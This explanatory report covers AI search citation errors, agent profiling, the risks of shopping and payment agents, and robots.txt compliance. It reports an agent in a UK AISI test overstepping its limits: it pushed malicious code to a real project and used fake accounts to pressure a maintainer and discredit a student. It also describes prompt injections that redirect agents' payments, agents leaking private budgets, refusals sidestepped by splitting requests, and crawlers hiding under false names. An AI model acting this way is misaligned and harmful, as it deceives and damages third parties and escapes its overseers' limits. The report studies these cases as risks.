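An agent may misreport what it has read even if none of the pages are deceptive. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a 2025 study from Columbia University's Tow Center, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to name each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. The researchers had chosen excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the source within its first three results, so the task was easy for a search engine. The task was also unusual, since few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation.

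For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to real audience questions. They found significant problems in 45% of answers and significant sourcing problems in 31%. Gemini accounted for many of the sourcing problems, which affected 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other three. The researchers had asked the assistants to use the participating broadcasters' own sources where possible, which may have made sourcing harder. Among the answers the BBC rated, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier, similar test to 37% in this one.

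The largest measurement from 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims: 4.1% conflicted with the pages, and for another 7.0% the researchers found nothing relevant in the text they could retrieve, though text they missed may have supported some of these. The quality of the sources was largely unrelated to the accuracy of the claims, so citing better websites would not solve the problem.

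This 11% is a share of claims and the EBU's 31% is a share of answers, so the two are not directly comparable. If an answer contains ten claims and each has an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is about 69%.

The measured rate of unsupported claims also depends on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two automatic checkers to examine 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a tool that summarises Reddit discussions. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were unsupported according to both. A difference of a few percentage points between two products may therefore reflect the checker rather than the product.

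An AI agent can cite a real source that does not support its claim, so a working link is now weak evidence of a good citation. Invented references were once the best-known fault of chatbots. In the Tow Center's test, which put 200 queries to each tool, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations from AI agents that answer biomedical questions and found that the agents had invented only 0.7%, but that 15.9% of the real ones pointed to a paper that did not support the claim.

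Many such errors arise when an agent condenses its notes. In deep research systems, one model often reads the pages, another writes notes and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each stage of three open-source systems against the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of passages extracted from a single document were faulty, compared with 62.0% of summaries that combined all the results of a search. These faults include missing citations as well as false statements. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support.

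Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it the original excerpts instead of another model's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%, with no loss in report quality. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test on 100 real research tasks in which even the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

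An answer can also cite a page correctly and still be wrong because the page is out of date. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old rules as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to the whole country. Elections seem especially difficult. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

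Citations protect only users who open them, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Errors also hurt the publishers an agent cites. In BBC research that the EBU quotes, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. Software can compare each claim with its source before the user sees the answer, but it will approve a false claim that matches a planted page.

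### Profiling people

Research agents can also harm people who never use them. If someone asks about a private individual, the agent may find that person's employer on one page, their running club on another and a relative's name on a third. Together, these facts can reveal where the person lives or which pseudonym they write under. PatronView's owner had to build a scraper to combine public records on donors, but now anyone with a chatbot can request a profile of one person.

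*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether an agent could identify people from very little information. The researchers took profiles of people whose identities they knew and used a model to remove personal web addresses, social media names and code repositories. They kept employers and other institutions, demographic details, interests and the names of connected people, which they considered too broad to identify anyone on their own. The agent then had to identify each person by searching the web and combining what it found. This used to require substantial human work, even when a model extracted the details. The people in the test had not been hiding, so they may have left more traces than someone who is careful to stay anonymous.

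An agent can build a profile of someone without breaking into anything. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of what language models can piece together about people, used only publicly available data. Operators can train agents to refuse questions about private individuals, but this would also block legitimate searches, such as a tenant checking a landlord or a journalist checking a source. A determined user can also get around the refusal by splitting the request into questions that look innocent. If the agent confuses two people with the same name, the person it misdescribes will probably never see the answer, so they can't correct it.

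## What can go wrong when an agent logs in, buys or books?

A research agent's mistake does no harm until someone relies on the answer, and the user can check the citations first. When an agent buys something, a mistake takes effect as soon as the seller's server accepts the order. If a user asks for a coffee grinder under $90 and the agent orders a spare part for one, the shop charges the card and starts packing the part. The user finds out from the receipt and then has to ask for a refund.

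### Shared passwords

The simplest way to let an agent use an account is to give it the password, but the agent can then do everything the account allows. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a grinder. The agent needs permission to place one order, at one shop, for up to $90. The shop password also lets it order anything else in stock, charge any saved card, change the delivery address and read years of past orders. The shop's software has no record that the user only wanted a grinder.

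Email accounts are riskier still, because many sites let customers reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. An agent that can read the mailbox may be able to get into accounts whose passwords it never received. Passwords are also hard to take back, because the user has to change the password everywhere they have used it, and the old one may remain in the agent's conversation history. A delegated credential, a limited and revocable permission that replaces the password, avoids most of these problems, but only if the shop or bank offers one.

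Agents also make fraud harder to detect. Banks and shops look for signs that a stranger is using a stolen card or account. But Srivastava and Paul (2026) point out in *Agentic Commerce Bench* that when an agent pays, the credential is held by the party it was issued to. A check for stolen credentials will therefore miss a dishonest seller who gets an agent to pay twice. Overcharging and duplicate billing are old card frauds that automated parties can now attempt at machine speed. Srivastava and Paul add that earlier security tests measured whether someone had manipulated an agent, and they know of none that measured whether someone had improperly taken money.

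### Wrong and duplicate orders

Agents rarely get simple, explicit instructions wrong. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop and told agents to pick a product within a budget, or one of a given colour or brand. They ran each task 50 times per product category. The newest models in the test, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, made almost no errors.

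Most real requests are less precise. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. In an interview of less than ten minutes, each employee described what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent judged an employee's taste well but evidently didn't know what they owned, and it bought them a snowboard identical to one they already had.

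An agent can also place a duplicate order by resending it after the connection drops. A dishonest seller may get an agent to pay twice by asking for the money again.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 recent models as agents that bought financial data with small amounts of real digital currency from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Each agent had a budget and had to submit an expense report, which software checked against the payment records. When a seller requested a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

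The 80 payment tasks fell into three groups, according to their main difficulty. The table gives the percentage that five of the models passed.

| Model | Calculation and accounting | Buying data within a budget | Dishonest sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96 | 100 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 89 | 100 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 85 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52 | 74 | 8 |

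Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but failed almost three quarters of the tasks with dishonest sellers, so a model's record on ordinary purchases is a poor predictor of how it will handle fraud. Of the 141 recorded scams, 112 were repeat charges or prices above the seller's own list. A buyer could catch both by checking its receipts and the price list.

An agent could fail a task without losing much money. In one task, Sonnet 5.5 failed because it paid a tenth of a cent for a data sheet it had already bought. Opus 5.5 refused the charge, bought the sheet from another seller for one cent and passed, although it spent more in total. The pass rates therefore measure whether an agent recognises an improper charge, a skill that matters more when the sums are larger. Each model attempted each task only once, and the company that developed the benchmark also runs the service the researchers used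 to access the models.

### Paying too much

An agent can buy the right product and still pay more than it should. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate with each other over the prices of 50 real products across electronics, vehicles and property. They gave both agents the retail price, and also gave the buyer's agent its user's budget and the seller's agent an estimate of the wholesale cost. They repeated each negotiation with five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

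Buying agents exceeded their users' budgets in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so users with less to spend were at greater risk.

Generous budgets led some buyers to overpay. Sellers often asked for the buyer's budget, and many buyers revealed it, although their instructions were to keep it private unless disclosure was necessary. Some then paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept any price within the budget, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of the buyers who got the largest average discount. A user who allows an agent to spend up to $90 on a $79 grinder may therefore pay more than one who sets a limit of $79.

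The outcome also depends on which side has the better model. Zhu and colleagues compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, with deals in which a weaker model took one side. The weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and earned 7% to 14% less as sellers.

Most of these models are now old, but Anthropic found a similar gap between two newer ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Alongside the real marketplace, it ran three simulated copies with the same people and goods, and in two of them each employee had an equal chance of getting either model. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are considerable because the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

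The employees did not notice, giving Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. A user with a weaker agent may therefore keep losing small amounts without seeing a reason to complain. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to the prices it obtained.

Buyers are especially vulnerable to fraud when they can't judge what they need. A car owner who hears that the brakes need replacing usually has to trust the mechanic. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets of this kind with GPT-5.1 agents as both buyers and sellers. When the agents dealt with each other over several rounds, the sellers committed widespread fraud, apparently because the buyers focused mostly on price and did too little to punish dishonesty.

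### Steering by sellers

Sellers and shops can influence an agent's choice without lying to it or hiding commands in a page. To measure this, Allouah and colleagues showed agents pages of eight products in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category, randomly changing each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored" so that they could estimate the effect of each change separately.

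Their statistical model gives each product a score that adds up the effects of its features. If product *j* has the score *U<sub>j</sub>*, the probability that the agent chooses it is

P(*j*) = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / [exp(*U*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*U*<sub>8</sub>)].

Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the leftmost column. The estimates imply that, given eight identical products, it would choose the one in the top left corner about 37% of the time and the one in the bottom right about 4%. Without any position effect, it would choose each product 12.5% of the time.

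A shop decides which product goes in the top row, so it can steer an agent that favours that row towards the product that earns the shop the most. Telling agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce this bias, and giving them a plain list of product data instead of a web page did not remove it. The favoured position can also change without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A user's agent could start buying different brands after an update, even if the shop and the user had changed nothing.

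The models also avoided products marked "Sponsored" and preferred those marked "Overall Pick", a label the shop itself awards. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. A 1% discount on an $89 grinder is only 89 cents, so the buyer loses little from each mistake. But sellers have less reason to cut prices if agents may overlook the cut.

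Allouah and colleagues also tested what happens when sellers adapt. They gave an AI system data on competitors' sales and had it rewrite a product's description to appeal to the shopping agents, without changing the product. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model.

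Speed can matter even more than wording. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market that Microsoft built, in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with the agents of 300 restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and services, received offers and paid for one. The researchers measured the customer's gain as

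*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what the complete order is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a meal with parking is worth $40 to a customer. Paying $18 at a restaurant with parking yields a gain of $22. Paying $15 at one without parking yields a loss of $15, although the meal is cheaper.

When the search returned only the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result, but they did not wait to compare offers. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from a faster sales agent than from better food or lower prices.

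Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more businesses that were unsuitable and then accepted poor early offers. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

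### Injected purchases and transfers

Prompt injection is more dangerous when the agent can pay. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses put false claims or injected commands in their descriptions. The false claims included invented awards, fake reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. One injected command told agents always to choose the attacker's restaurant, and another was disguised as an emergency alert about the attacker's competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and injected commands often made them send all their payments to the attacker.

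Better models have not eliminated the risk. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, persistent attackers sometimes got even Claude Sonnet 5 to change something on a site. That could mean altering a minor setting or, on a banking site, transferring money.

An injected transfer is usually worse than an injected purchase. Purchased goods have to be delivered to an address, and the shop may be able to cancel the order before dispatch, whereas a thief who receives a transfer can move the money on within minutes. Digital currency is the extreme case. Chen and colleagues note that, in the system they tested, a settled payment is not reversed even if the agent realises its mistake a moment later.

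Attackers can also talk to a payment agent directly. For *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), a public contest offered $6,500 in prizes to people who tried to get money out of a simulated bank run by an AI agent. Participants made 4,371 attempts, which Uchibeke then replayed against 14 models. A transfer can fail because the model refuses to request it or because separate software blocks it. An easily fooled model may therefore lose much less money than a more resistant one if only the first has software around it that blocks such payments. Uchibeke observes that nearly all published tests measure only the model's behaviour.

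### Harm to third parties

An agent can harm people other than its user and the seller. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table on Saturday, and the agent books tables at three restaurants while the user decides. The user can cancel for free, but other customers can't get those tables in the meantime, and two of the restaurants may end up with empty seats. The same can happen with hotel rooms, or with goods that a shop reserves when someone adds them to a cart. One agent does little damage, but thousands could tie up much of the available stock, just as many individually harmless crawler visits can overload a server. This is a prediction based on how booking systems work, and the scale of the problem is unknown.

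The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has better evidence that agents can create fake accounts and deceive people. In July 2026, its staff set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

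In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When a student warned the maintainer about the code, the agent used a separate fake account to try to discredit the student, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

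Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate does not apply to shopping agents, because the public cannot use the model in the form that AISI tested and the task involved breaking into a network. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules, but it behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. It used deception to complete its task, though nobody had told it to.

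To investigate how far the model understood what it was doing, AISI later recreated the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Asking an agent whether a planned action is acceptable therefore does not reliably prevent the action. AISI (2026) considers the findings relevant beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised.

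A similar case occurred outside the laboratory. Anthropic recounts that an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, after he rejected its code. The agent was trying to make him reverse the decision. The maintainer had not asked for the agent's help and had no control over it.

### Evidence of actual losses

The matplotlib incident is a documented harm, but it didn't involve a purchase. The evidence on purchases comes mostly from simulations. *Project Deal* and *Agent Money Benchmark* used real money, but in the first, colleagues traded goods for about $20 on average, and in the second, payments were a few cents or less. Neither can show how much ordinary customers lose.

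Six major banks warned in September 2026 that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). The headline of TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* suggests that some banks are already taking action. These warnings deserve attention because banks see fraud early, but they do not measure the risk, and banks have a commercial interest in who gets access to their customers' accounts.

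Actual losses may be hard to count, because the seller's records may not show whether the customer or an agent made a purchase. A count of complaints would also have missed the employees who got worse prices from Haiku.

Laboratory tests are often too small to detect rare errors. Three of the 12 models that Chen and colleagues tested made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks. But an agent that makes such an error in 1% of tasks still has about a 45% chance of getting through 80 tasks without one (0.99<sup>80</sup> ≈ 0.45). A perfect score on a test of this size can't show that an agent is safe enough to make thousands of payments.

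### Illustration: the same error rate, very different losses

How much a 1% error rate costs depends on what the agent is doing. The expected loss is

*L* = *N* × *p* × *v* × (1 − *r*),

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* the share that go wrong, *v* the value of each mistaken payment and *r* the share of that value the user recovers. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Shop orders | Bank transfers |
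|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful errors, at 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Value of each | $80 | $2,000 |
| Total value of the errors | $800 | $20,000 |
| Share recovered | 70% | 20% |
| Expected loss | $240 | $16,000 |

The agent is equally reliable in both columns, but the user loses about 67 times as much on the transfers as on the orders. Each mistaken transfer is worth 25 times as much as a mistaken order, and the user fails to recover 80% of its value, compared with 30% for an order.

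Cutting the loss on transfers to $240 through accuracy alone would require an error rate of 0.015%, or about one error in 6,700 tasks. Limits and reversibility can achieve much of that reduction without a better model. If a cap limited every mistaken transfer to $200, the expected loss would fall to $1,600, though the user would have to handle larger payments some other way. Raising the recovered share from 20% to 60% would save $8,000, the same as halving the error rate.

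Real recovery rates are uncertain. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for someone whose agent makes a financial mistake as unclear. The calculation also treats errors as accidents, equally likely on every task. An attacker would aim for the largest payments and those hardest to reverse, so an agent that makes few mistakes on average could still lose far more than the formula predicts.

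## How does robots.txt work, and do crawlers obey it?

Site owners were using robots.txt to direct crawlers almost three decades before AI agents began making purchases, but each crawler's operator decides whether to follow it.

Robots.txt dates from 1994, when crawlers were overwhelming the website of the developer Martijn Koster. In *Important*, a message to a mailing list for web developers, Koster (1994) proposed a standard that needed no changes to servers or browsers and called it a "partial solution". Developers of crawlers, then usually called robots, agreed on a version that June. Their text, which the free-software project GNU reproduces, describes robots that "swamped servers with rapid-fire requests" and others that set off scripts with side effects, "such as voting".

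Search engines adopted robots.txt, but for 25 years it had no official standard, and developers interpreted it in slightly different ways, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued one in September 2022 as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022).

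### How a crawler reads the file

The file is always at /robots.txt and consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more lines naming crawlers, followed by rules that allow or disallow paths. A path is the part of a page's address after the domain name.

The crawler looks for a group of rules with its own name. If it finds one, it follows that group and ignores the rest of the file. If it finds several, it combines their rules. If it finds none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if there is no such group, it may fetch everything.

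The crawler then compares the path of the page with each rule in its group. A rule matches if the page's path begins with the path in the rule, so "Disallow: /" matches every page on the site. If several rules match, the longest one applies. If an allow rule and a disallow rule are equally long, the crawler should follow the allow rule. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

If the crawler can't get the file, what it may do depends on the error. If the server replies that the file doesn't exist, or sends any other error code from 400 to 499, the crawler may fetch anything. If the server fails, with a code from 500 to 599, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. After a long failure, for example 30 days, it may act as though there were no file. A server that refuses a request usually sends code 403, so a firewall that blocks access to robots.txt leaves the crawler free,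 under the standard, to fetch every page it can reach.

Crawlers may keep a copy of robots.txt and should normally refresh it within 24 hours, so a new ban might not take effect for a day.

Koster and colleagues state that the rules in robots.txt "are not a form of access authorization". A server will still send a disallowed page to any program that requests it, unless the owner has protected the page another way, such as with a password. The file can even help an intruder, because anyone can read it and a line such as "Disallow: /customer-backup/" reveals where the backup is.

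### Four requests to the coffee grinder shop

Suppose the shop wants to keep GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, off the site entirely. It also wants to keep all other crawlers out of its checkout pages, except for a help page about payment. Its robots.txt reads:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Allow: /checkout/help
```

| Crawler | Path requested | Group that applies | Longest matching rule | Result |
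|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | /grinders/steel | GPTBot | Disallow: / | Barred |
| GPTBot | /checkout/help | GPTBot | Disallow: / | Barred |
| ClaudeBot | /checkout/help | * | Allow: /checkout/help | Allowed |
| ClaudeBot | /checkout/pay | * | Disallow: /checkout/ | Barred |

Both rules in the asterisk group match the third request. The allow rule applies because it is longer, at 14 characters to the disallow rule's 10. This exception does not apply to GPTBot, which follows only the group that names it.

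This can also open pages by mistake. If the shop later adds a group for Googlebot that contains only "Allow: /", Googlebot no longer falls under the asterisk group and may crawl the checkout. ClaudeBot would also be allowed to crawl a page at /checkout, because that path lacks the final slash and so does not begin with "/checkout/".

### Who uses the file

The number of sites that mention AI crawlers in robots.txt rose quickly in 2023. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted these sites in the HTTP Archive, a regular survey of millions of websites. None named GPTBot before August 2023, when OpenAI announced it. Almost 125,000 did by the end of that month, and 578,000 did by November.

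How many sites bar AI crawlers depends on the kind of site. The table compares three studies.

| Sites | Date | Share barring at least one AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Very popular sites (2,551) | October 2024 | 12–14% |
| Other popular sites (37,904) | October 2024 | 8–10% |
| Reputable news sites (3,179) | 2025 | 60.0% |
| Misinformation sites (493) | 2025 | 9.1% |
| Startups (569) | October 2026 | 3.2%, counting training crawlers only |

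The figures for popular sites come from Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, presented at the Internet Measurement Conference. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of these sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, and many of them belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. A ban can therefore be a first step in negotiating a license. Another 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot, including shops that may have hoped to attract customers and popular misinformation sites that may have hoped to influence the models.

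*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the accuracy of mostly English-language media. The share of reputable sites that barred at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share among misinformation sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and misinformation sites fewer than one. Differences in site popularity did not fully explain the gap.

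The researchers worry that AI companies will collect a larger proportion of false material, but they did not examine any training data. Another of their results also weakens the argument. When they sent requests under ClaudeBot's name, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse them, so in practice that crawler had about the same access to both groups.

Startups have little reason to block AI crawlers, since their websites exist to attract customers. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 600 software and finance companies from the directory of the startup investor Y Combinator and could determine the rules on 569 sites. Their own company sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they fixed their method before collecting the data. Only three sites barred an AI search crawler,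 and 18 barred a training crawler. The robots.txt files of 98 sites named GPTBot, but only 11 sites barred it from any of the six common pages checked. Counting the sites that mention a crawler would therefore greatly overstate how many block it.

Surveys of the wider web have produced conflicting results, partly because they count different things. *State of Web Access 2026*, by the web-scraping company Zyte, found that 12.7% of about 11,100 leading sites barred AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% barred all bots. Liu and colleagues had found that fewer than 2% of the popular sites they studied banned all crawlers, a difference too large for sampling error to explain.

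Bans seem to have become more common again in late 2026. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, found that 12.8% of robots.txt files disallowed GPTBot on 5 October and 21.5% did on 30 November, though the two scans covered slightly different numbers of files. GPTBot is also the AI crawler that site owners most often explicitly allow, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a file that would set terms and prices for access.

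People who want to keep AI crawlers away often lack the means. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of those said they would probably use it, although 77% did not trust AI companies to respect it. One asked why "a polite notice on a website" would stop these companies if copyright doesn't. The sample may overrepresent people with strong feelings about AI, because the researchers recruited through artists' professional networks and 83% of respondents had already taken some action against AI.

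The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services, and only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly. None of the artists using it had done so. Squarespace offers a switch that adds a ban on ten AI crawlers, but only 49 of the 293 artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. In describing the switch, Squarespace promised that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but it could not guarantee this because crawlers can ignore robots.txt.

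### Do crawlers obey?

The large AI companies' own crawlers mostly obey robots.txt. Liu and colleagues tested this on two small websites from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt file barred all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's barred each AI crawler by name. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and the crawlers of Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file.

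Smaller operators were much less likely to follow robots.txt. The researchers asked thousands of add-on apps in ChatGPT's store to open a page on the test sites. Behind the apps that could open it, they identified 23 separate outside fetchers. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one both read and obeyed it.

The test sites contained only basic text and images, so crawlers may treat a newspaper's archive differently. But the result is good evidence that the main companies' software can follow the rules and normally does.

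Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, found much lower compliance among a broader range of bots. They placed three increasingly strict robots.txt files on one website for two weeks each. The first asked bots to wait between requests, the second limited which pages they could fetch, and the third barred them from the whole site. Average compliance was 62% with the first file, 31% with the second and 26% with the third. Some bots never checked the file.

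The three percentages measure slightly different behaviour. A bot that makes one request an hour meets almost any waiting rule, even if it has never read the file. It can comply with a full ban only by reading the file and leaving. Part of the drop from 62% to 31% may therefore come from bots that had complied by chance. The later figures are probably closer to the share of bot activity that the file controls.

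Industry counts suggest that violations are becoming more common. According to TollBit (2025), which sells publishers tools to charge bots for access, the share of AI bot requests that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gives a TollBit figure of about 30% for late 2025. But this share can rise even if bots behave the same way, because a bot that ignores robots.txt will commit more violations as site owners close more pages to it.

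TollBit's figures also include user-triggered fetchers, and some operators say robots.txt may not apply to these. PPC Land (2026) reports that, for the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified had reached disallowed addresses on European sites. This figure is not comparable with the earlier ones, which are shares of requests rather than of fetchers. PPC Land adds that a low violation count for a new fetcher may only mean that few sites have named it in their robots.txt files yet.

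### False names

All these counts depend on knowing who sent each request, but a program can put any name in its user-agent string. A scraper may call itself GPTBot or Googlebot because many sites let well-known crawlers in. If it ignores robots.txt, the site's log appears to show a violation by OpenAI or Google.

Impostors distort measured compliance most when the rules are strict. If a genuine crawler makes 900 requests that obey a mild rule, and an impostor using its name makes 100 that break it, the log shows 90% compliance. Suppose the site owner then bars the crawler completely. The genuine crawler requests only robots.txt, say ten times, while the impostor makes the same 100 requests. Apparent compliance falls to 9%, although the genuine crawler obeyed the rules both times.

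Kim and colleagues looked for impostors using another crawler's name by checking which network each request came from, since a company's crawlers usually come from the same few networks. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues note in their summary of the study that impostors caused some of the recorded non-compliance. Liu and colleagues compared requests with the IP addresses that operators publish. If an operator published none, they checked whether other people had seen the same crawler at similar addresses.

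Neither check is reliable for a crawler that runs on rented servers. The workshop paper *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions* (Hardie, 2024) mentions reports that ClaudeBot ignored robots.txt and kept changing its IP address within Amazon's cloud. Anyone can rent a server there and call their crawler ClaudeBot, so some of those reports may have been about impostors. ClaudeBot obeyed robots.txt in the later test by Liu and colleagues.

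False names can also hide violations. In August 2025, Cloudflare documented Perplexity, an AI search company, fetching pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. *terms.txt* reports that the requests used undeclared names and came from changing networks. A study that sorts requests by name would have recorded Perplexity's crawler as obedient on those sites and attributed the hidden requests to someone else.

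### Why search engines had more reason to obey

Hardie attributes the long success of robots.txt partly to an exchange in which site owners let search engines crawl their pages and got visitors in return. Search engines lost little by obeying the file, because few owners wanted to keep them out. If a search engine disobeyed, an angry owner could block its crawler's addresses or feed it garbage, which would make the search results worse. Few owners want to keep Google out even now, and publishers are far less likely to bar Googlebot than other crawlers, according to Cloudflare's *Google’s AI advantage*.

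A training crawler sends sites no visitors, so many more owners want to keep it out, and its operator loses data each time it respects a ban. The best material is often behind these bans. *terms.txt* cites an audit of widely used training datasets, which found that restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in April 2023 and more than 5% a year later. Among the most actively maintained sites, they covered more than a quarter.

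Violations are also harder to prove. A search engine that ignores a ban may list the page in its results, which exposes the violation, but a model's output rarely shows where the information came from. Hardie points out that even if an owner finds their text in a model's output, the operator may have copied it from another site that had no ban.

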